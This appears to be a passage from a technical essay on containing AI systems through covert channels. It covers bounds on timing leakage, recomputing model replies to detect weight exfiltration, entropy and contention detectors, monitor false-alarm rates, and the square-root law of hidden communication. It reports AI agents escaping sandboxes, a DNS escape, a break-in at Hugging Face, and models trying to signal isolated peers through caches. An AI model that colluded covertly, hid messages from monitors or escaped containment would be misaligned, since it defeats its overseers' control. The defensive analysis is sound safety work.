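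If there is no limit on how long one answer may take, *T* is the total running time. *M* usually grows in proportion to *T*, so the bound grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of *T* (polylogarithmic growth). The limit in Deterland instead grows linearly with time. At 10 bits per second, it reaches 864,000 bits in a day.

With a single schedule, one slow type of request delays all the others. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each type its own predictions until it has missed a set number of times. After that, misses by any type slow it down. This makes the system faster but loosens the bound, because each extra type gives the sender more misses to use.

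The paper tests this with a program that relayed traffic between a web browser and real websites. Loading one page took 49 requests. Grouping these into seven types made the page take about 30% longer to load and kept the bound on leakage below 850 bits for 100,000 requests. With only two types, the bound was tighter, but loading took almost three times as long.

A bound of 850 bits still leaves room for three 256-bit keys. The mitigator would probably also add more delay with a language model, because some answers take far longer to write than others. Many chat services send each piece of a reply as soon as it is ready, which gives the model many outputs to delay instead of one. An operator can avoid this by sending the whole reply at once.

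### Recomputing the model's replies

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to limit hidden messages in free text. Its threat model is an attacker who has taken over an inference server and hides the model's weights in ordinary replies to users.

Their method works because a language model's replies are nearly reproducible. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who repeats the calculation with the same model, prompt and seed will usually get the same token. Small rounding differences, such as those caused by changes in batch size, can occasionally change the result. In their experiments, these differences left only about 2% of tokens undetermined.

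Another machine logs every prompt, reply and seed. A separate verification server, which has a trusted copy of the model, recomputes a random sample of the replies. It can check every token of a reply in one pass, which takes much less compute than generating the reply. For each token, it estimates the probability that honest inference with that seed would have produced it, and flags the token if that probability is too low.

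An attacker who wants to avoid being flagged can choose only among the tokens that the verifier would accept. If *A*ₜ is the number of acceptable tokens at position *t*, the whole reply can carry at most

Σ log₂ *A*ₜ

Suppose a reply has 500 tokens, and the verifier would accept either of two tokens at ten positions and only one token at each of the others. The reply can then carry at most 10 bits. Without verification, the limit for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would be about 8,300 bits.

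In practice the verifier has to be more lenient, because about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens from one of the models looked as suspicious as possible. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second check, on whether the token was among the model's top few choices before the random numbers were applied. In their main results, a token that fails the likelihood test but ranks in the top eight counts only as "suspicious". An attacker can use such a token to send at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

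Tests of the method used four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days. In that time, the company might notice the attacker or replace the model.

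The paper gives two different figures for how often the verifier flags honest output. The abstract states a rate below 10⁻² (1%), while the list of contributions states 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times lower. If the rate applies to each token, anyone investigating the alarms would face about one false alarm per 20 replies of 500 tokens at the lower rate, but could face five per reply at the higher one.

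The bound assumes the attacker has no side channels, such as timing or power use. A compromised server that could signal by delaying its replies would get around the bound, so an operator would also need something like predictive mitigation. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the verification server and the logs are trustworthy, and that the attacker can't predict which replies the verifier will check. They leave open how much more an attacker could send by choosing prompts that produce more undetermined tokens.

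The method detects a server that departs from honest inference, but Rinberg and colleagues note that it doesn't protect against a model that reveals its weights as intended behaviour. It also wouldn't catch an untrusted model that hides a customer's records in the wording of its output, because the verifier would run the same model on the same records and get the same words.

The method also depends on the secret being large. At 10 bits per reply, a compromised server could still leak a 256-bit key in 26 replies.

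### When one bit is enough

Schroeder de Witt uses the term "strategic confinement" for the problem of confining senders and receivers that can reason about what to communicate. Such a sender can use even one bit to convey the most harmful fact, so limiting how much information leaks doesn't necessarily limit the harm.

He argues that a limit on information supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these is also true:

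- The sender isn't strategic.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough knowledge to settle on a harmful fact to communicate.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact they could choose.

The harm a one-bit yes/no answer can do depends on the secret. If the secret is a random 256-bit key, one bit raises the attacker's chance of guessing it from 2⁻²⁵⁶ to 2⁻²⁵⁵, which is harmless. But if the secret is whether a patient has a particular diagnosis, one bit reveals all of it. The bound is correct in both cases but doesn't distinguish between them, so Schroeder de Witt is right that it doesn't limit harm.

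Min-entropy can even make the harmful leak look smaller. Suppose 1 patient in 100 has the diagnosis. An attacker who always guesses "no" is right 99% of the time, and an answer that reveals the truth raises this to 100%. The leakage is log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits, even though the attacker now knows about every patient who has the diagnosis.

Quantitative information flow also has measures that count some guesses as more valuable than others. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges this but points out that the analyst must specify in advance what the attacker values, while strategic agents can choose this for themselves. An analyst could cover every choice by calculating the worst case over all the facts in the data, though that would be difficult for a large database.

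But his third condition seems too weak. If half of all patients have the diagnosis, its entropy is 1 bit. A channel with a 10% error rate carries only about 0.53 bits, which satisfies the condition, but the receiver would still be right about 90% of the time. An operator should use the stricter version he gives elsewhere, which requires the channel to carry "almost no information" about the harmful fact.

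The argument also leaves out that a yes/no answer has no room for a second message, which helps the defender. If a customer asks about a parcel and the model uses its answer to reveal a diagnosis, the answer about the parcel will sometimes be wrong. An operator who compares answers with the order records could catch a model that did this often. But a single wrong answer might go unnoticed, and one may be enough for the leak. In free text, the model could send the same bit while still answering correctly.

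The operator can also withhold sensitive data that the model doesn't need, such as medical records from a model that answers questions about parcels. This doesn't prevent models from coordinating, because the bit may convey the sender's own decision rather than something it read. Schroeder de Witt suggests designing systems to limit the harm that any remaining communication can cause. For example, if one model writes code and another reviews it, the operator could require a person to approve any change that would be dangerous if the two were cooperating.

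## Can covert-channel use be detected where absence is not proved?

An operator can often detect sustained use of a covert channel, but a short message may well go unnoticed. The shared resource matrix and channel measurements show whether a channel exists. A run-time detector is meant to flag when programs are using one, which matters most for paths that no proof covers, such as the memory bus. Because a detector can miss signals, the lack of an alarm does not prove that the channel is unused.

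Cabuk, Brodley and Shields (2004), in *IP Covert Timing Channels*, give two reasons to detect network channels instead of only disrupting them. Random delays may not stop a sender that transmits slowly. Detection also lets the operator identify the leaking machine and the outside address receiving the data.

### Regular gaps between packets

Cabuk and colleagues built a timing channel from ordinary network packets, the small units in which computers send data. The sender and receiver agree on a time interval. In each interval, the sender transmits one packet to mean 1 or none to mean 0. The packets' contents can be harmless, so a filter that reads only the contents won't detect the channel.

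The detector uses only the gaps between packets. In most ordinary traffic, these gaps vary a lot at some times and little at others. If a covert sender never changes its code, the amount of variation stays about the same. The test therefore divides the gaps into groups, calculates the standard deviation σ of each group, and compares every pair of groups:

regularity = standard deviation of |σᵢ − σⱼ| / σᵢ, over all pairs with *i* < *j*

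Suppose three groups of ordinary traffic have standard deviations of 10, 40 and 20 milliseconds. The relative differences between them are 3, 1 and 0.5, which gives a score of about 1.3. Three groups from a covert sender might have standard deviations of 20, 21 and 20 milliseconds, which gives a suspiciously low score of about 0.03.

A second test measures how many gaps are nearly equal, because a packet-or-silence channel produces clusters of gaps at multiples of the interval. Cabuk and colleagues reported that both tests could distinguish their channel from other traffic, and that other methods worked when the sender tried to make its timing less regular. How well detection worked depended on the type of traffic the channel was hidden in.

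Berk, Giani and Cybenko (2005) looked for traffic that comes close to the channel's capacity, because a sender that wants the highest possible rate has to use its symbols in particular proportions. One of their tests assumes that ordinary gaps between packets follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), which is often untrue of real traffic.

### Entropy tests

In *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, Gianvecchio and Wang (2007) wanted a test that would work on many channels. They found that earlier methods either targeted one channel or were too sensitive to normal variation in network traffic. Their method measures entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a series of gaps between packets.

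For example, suppose we label each gap as short (S) or long (L), and a sender produces S L S L S L S L. Half the gaps are short, so the entropy of a single gap is 1 bit. But anyone who knows the last gap can predict the next one, so the conditional entropy (the uncertainty that remains once the earlier gaps are known) is zero. If a coin toss decided each gap, both entropies would be 1 bit. Ordinary traffic usually falls in between. A covert channel can match ordinary traffic's mix of short and long gaps and still put them in an unusual order.

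Conditional entropy is hard to measure from a small sample. A long pattern of gaps may occur only once, and then whatever followed it looks perfectly predictable. Gianvecchio and Wang therefore used a corrected version, which researchers had developed for biological signals such as heart recordings:

CCE(*m*) = CE(*m*) + *u*(*m*) × EN

CE(*m*) is the measured conditional entropy of a gap given the *m* − 1 gaps before it, *u*(*m*) is the proportion of patterns of length *m* that occur only once, and EN is the entropy of a single gap. As *m* grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The lowest total is the best estimate available from the data.

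They calculated the entropy of single gaps using 65,536 size categories, to detect small changes in the mix of sizes. For the corrected conditional entropy, they used only five categories, to detect changes in the order of the gaps. They chose five by comparing 100 samples of web traffic, of 2,000 gaps each, with shuffled copies. With five to eight categories, the scores of the real and shuffled samples never overlapped.

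The channels Gianvecchio and Wang considered included the packet-or-silence channel, a channel that imitates the gaps between packets in recorded traffic, and JitterBug, a keyboard device that leaks what a user types by slightly delaying the keypresses. The imitation channel has almost the same mix of gaps as ordinary traffic, so a test that ignores their order has little evidence for telling the two apart. Gianvecchio and Wang reported that the two entropy measures together were very effective.

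The method relies on ordinary traffic having structure that a covert message would disturb. Gianvecchio and Wang note that it doesn't apply to events that are random and independent.

In a later study of more channels, *Analytic Study of Features for the Detection of Covert Timing Channels*, Iglesias Vázquez, Annessi and Zseby (2017) used ten published techniques to examine which traffic features are useful for detection. But a detector that works on published channels may fail on a new one, and a capable model could write one. In *Network covert channels*, Cabuk limits his claim about traffic analysis to channels with no further disguise.

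### Recurring contention in the processor

Network tests can't detect a cache channel because, as Tom's Hardware points out, it produces no network traffic. Chen and Venkataramani's CC-Hunter (2014) instead looks for patterns in counts of hardware contention, such as how often one program makes another wait for the memory bus.

A sender that floods the bus to signal a 1 creates dense bursts of contention and must repeat them to send a message. CC-Hunter divides time into short intervals, counts the conflicts in each, and checks whether unusually busy intervals form a separate group that keeps recurring. Two ordinary programs might cause zero to three conflicts in nearly every interval, while a covert pair might also produce many intervals with about 20.

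For caches, CC-Hunter tracks which program evicts the other's data. When a sender and receiver take turns, their evictions form a repeating cycle. CC-Hunter detects this cycle with autocorrelation, which compares the series of evictions with a delayed copy of itself and gives a high score when the delay matches the length of the cycle.

Chen and Venkataramani tested the detector in a simulated processor on three channels, which used the memory bus, the integer divider and a shared cache. It detected all three at several transmission speeds. However, the design adds circuits to the processor, so an operator who rents ordinary servers can't simply install it. The performance counters in existing processors are a partial substitute, but they generally don't record whose data a program evicted from the cache.

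Each counter also covers only one piece of hardware. Counters for a core's caches and circuits wouldn't detect the channel that Song and colleagues found between separate GPUs, because that signal travels through the memory controller.

### Monitoring the model

These detectors all monitor a channel, while OpenAI's recent system monitors the model that might be using it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system with several stages. Classifiers that use little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

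OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert is about a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers.

Monitoring an agent's reasoning and actions could catch it while it is still writing the code for a cache channel, whatever hardware the channel would use. But this only works if the reasoning and actions reveal what the agent is doing, a quality that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls monitorability. Its example is a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to catch than one that doesn't.

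After the October 2026 containment tests, OpenAI added checks to detect models trying to collaborate, according to Engadget. Punto Informatico says the updated monitoring is meant to detect communication through the processor's cache. Neither outlet reports a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so it is hard to say how well the checks work. OpenAI could measure the detection rate, because its strongest models now continuously try to communicate with agents they are meant to be isolated from. But a model asked to build a channel has no particular reason to hide its activity, so the rate might be lower for a model that has one.

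More evidence exists about how fast the monitoring reacts to other behaviour. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack on Hugging Face through its new system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the attack when it built the system.

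The DNS escape in September was a fairer test. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the training run didn't stop automatically as expected, and that it took more than two hours for somebody to stop it by hand.

A two-hour delay matters much more for small secrets than for large ones. At 10 bits per second, a covert channel could leak 281 encryption keys of 256 bits in that time. Even the 2017 cloud channel, at 45 kilobytes per second, would leak only about 0.03% of a terabyte of model weights.

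### A thousand false alarms a day

Covert traffic is probably rare, which makes even an accurate detector hard to use. Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 time windows a day, of which 10 contain covert traffic. It flags 99% of the covert windows and 0.1% of the innocent ones.

| Type of window | Number per day | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Covert | 10 | About 10 |
| Innocent | 999,990 | About 1,000 |

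Only about one alarm in 100 is real. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, checking them all takes about 500 hours a day, enough work for more than 60 people.

Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.001%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below that, the operator would need to run it on about 300,000 innocent windows without a single alarm, and those windows would have to resemble the operator's own workloads.

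One solution is to check each alarm with a second test that uses more computation, as OpenAI's system does. Suppose the second test confirms 90% of real alarms and 1% of false ones. About 9 real alarms and 10 false ones then remain each day, which a small team could handle. But this calculation holds only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If an unusual but harmless program triggers both tests, more false alarms will get through.

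Another solution is to count alarms for each agent. If 1,000 agents share the million windows equally, each agent averages about one false alarm a day. An agent that sends covert traffic in 10 windows gets about 11 alarms. The operator could investigate only agents with at least eight alarms in a day. If false alarms were spread at random, an innocent agent would reach eight about once in 100,000 days. In practice, some innocent agents would cause far more alarms than others, so the operator would need to know what is normal for each type of work.

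This works because the sender used the channel ten times. An agent that used it once would have about two alarms, like many innocent agents.

### The square-root law

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2013) proved that over *n* uses of a noisy channel, a sender can reliably send on the order of √*n* bits while staying hidden from even the best detector. If the sender tries to send more than that as *n* grows, either the detector will almost certainly notice or the receiver won't be able to read the message reliably.

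The square root comes from the way random variation adds up. Suppose a machine with no covert traffic is slow in half of all time windows, at random. In 10,000 windows, about 5,000 will be slow, with a standard deviation of 50. A sender that causes 50 extra slow windows is hard to distinguish from chance, while one that causes 1,000 is easy to detect. In 1,000,000 windows, the standard deviation is 500, so with 100 times as many windows the sender can hide only 10 times as many extra slow ones. Each extra slow window carries a limited amount of information, so the length of the hidden message also grows only tenfold.

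A detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real message. If it ignores the evidence and guesses, the probabilities of these two mistakes add up to 1. The sender is "hidden" if even the best detector can't bring that sum much below 1.

The theorem is about radio-like channels with Gaussian noise (random variation that follows a bell curve), and it has several conditions:

- The detector's own view must be noisy. If the operator knows exactly what an innocent run would look like, the sender has nothing to hide in. Recomputing a model's replies uses this idea, because the replies are nearly reproducible.
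- The detector must know how the noise normally behaves. If an operator knows a machine's usual load only to within 1%, a sender that changes it by less than 1% may stay hidden however long the operator watches. The hidden message can then grow in proportion to *n*.
- The sender and receiver must share a secret in advance that the detector doesn't know. Two copies of a model have the same weights, but the developer has those weights too, so it isn't clear that they would count as a secret.

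A shared cache doesn't have simple Gaussian noise, and nobody knows exactly how a busy server normally behaves. The law is therefore more useful as a guide to how hidden messages grow than as a guarantee for a particular machine.

It helps to put numbers on the growth. Suppose a channel allows a million uses per second. A sender that doesn't care about detection sends one bit per use, while one that wants to stay hidden can send 0.1 × √*n* bits in *n* uses. (The factor of 0.1 is invented. The real one depends on the channel and on how much risk the sender accepts.)

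| Secret | Size | Time without hiding | Time while staying hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes/no decision | 1 bit | 1 microsecond | 0.1 milliseconds |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 0.3 milliseconds | About 7 seconds |
| A terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion bits | About 93 days | About 200 trillion years |

A message with 10 times as many bits takes 100 times as long to send undetected. Detection is therefore a strong defence against the theft of model weights, which are large, provided somebody acts on the alarm. It does little to stop one model from sending another a short signal to go ahead, because the signal ends before the detector has much evidence.

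Splitting the theft between many pairs of agents helps the attacker only if the operator examines each pair separately. 100 pairs can then send 100 times as much as one pair. If the operator combines the evidence from all of them, the square-root law applies to the total number of uses, and they can send only 10 times as much.

### Combining detection with a proof

Proofs, capacity limits and detectors suit different parts of the problem. A proof rules out the channels it covers, even for one-bit messages that a detector would miss, so the operator has fewer places to watch. If time protection were fully proved and the hardware obeyed its contract, the operator could concentrate on the memory bus, the GPUs and the model's permitted outputs.

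A capacity limit makes detection more useful for the channels that remain. At 10 bits per second, Deterland's limit with 100-millisecond intervals, a sender that didn't mind being caught could leak a 256-bit key in 26 seconds. If the square-root law applied with the same factor of 0.1, a sender that wanted to stay hidden would need about 7.6 days. It could leak only about 93 bits in one day, so an operator who replaced the key daily would be fairly safe. The hidden sender could still leak a yes/no decision in about 10 seconds.

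Even an imperfect detector makes it riskier to use a channel for long. A model that expects an alarm to end its run has to choose between sending quickly and continuing to operate. The detector won't deter a model that needs to send only one message and has no reason to keep running afterwards.

The operator also has to keep the response to an alarm from becoming a channel. If one agent's suspicious behaviour makes the operator pause every agent on the machine, the others can see that something happened. An agent could then send a bit by choosing whether to trigger an alarm.

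Detectors can also test the assumptions behind a proof that a channel is closed. Time protection, for example, works only if the kernel finishes each switch before the padding ends, so the kernel could record every late switch. If the assumptions are correct, no switch is late, so a single late switch shows that one of them is wrong, and the operator doesn't have to search through false alarms.

An operator can also periodically run their own sender and receiver and measure whether any information gets through. They know when the test sender is active, so rare events are not a problem here either. Repeating the test after every update to the processor's internal code would be sensible, since an update could change what a flush clears.

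An operator can't tell from a late switch whether a model caused it on purpose, and may not be able to tell from a failed test which assumption is wrong. In both cases the theorem no longer applies to that machine, and the operator should treat the channel as open until somebody finds the cause.
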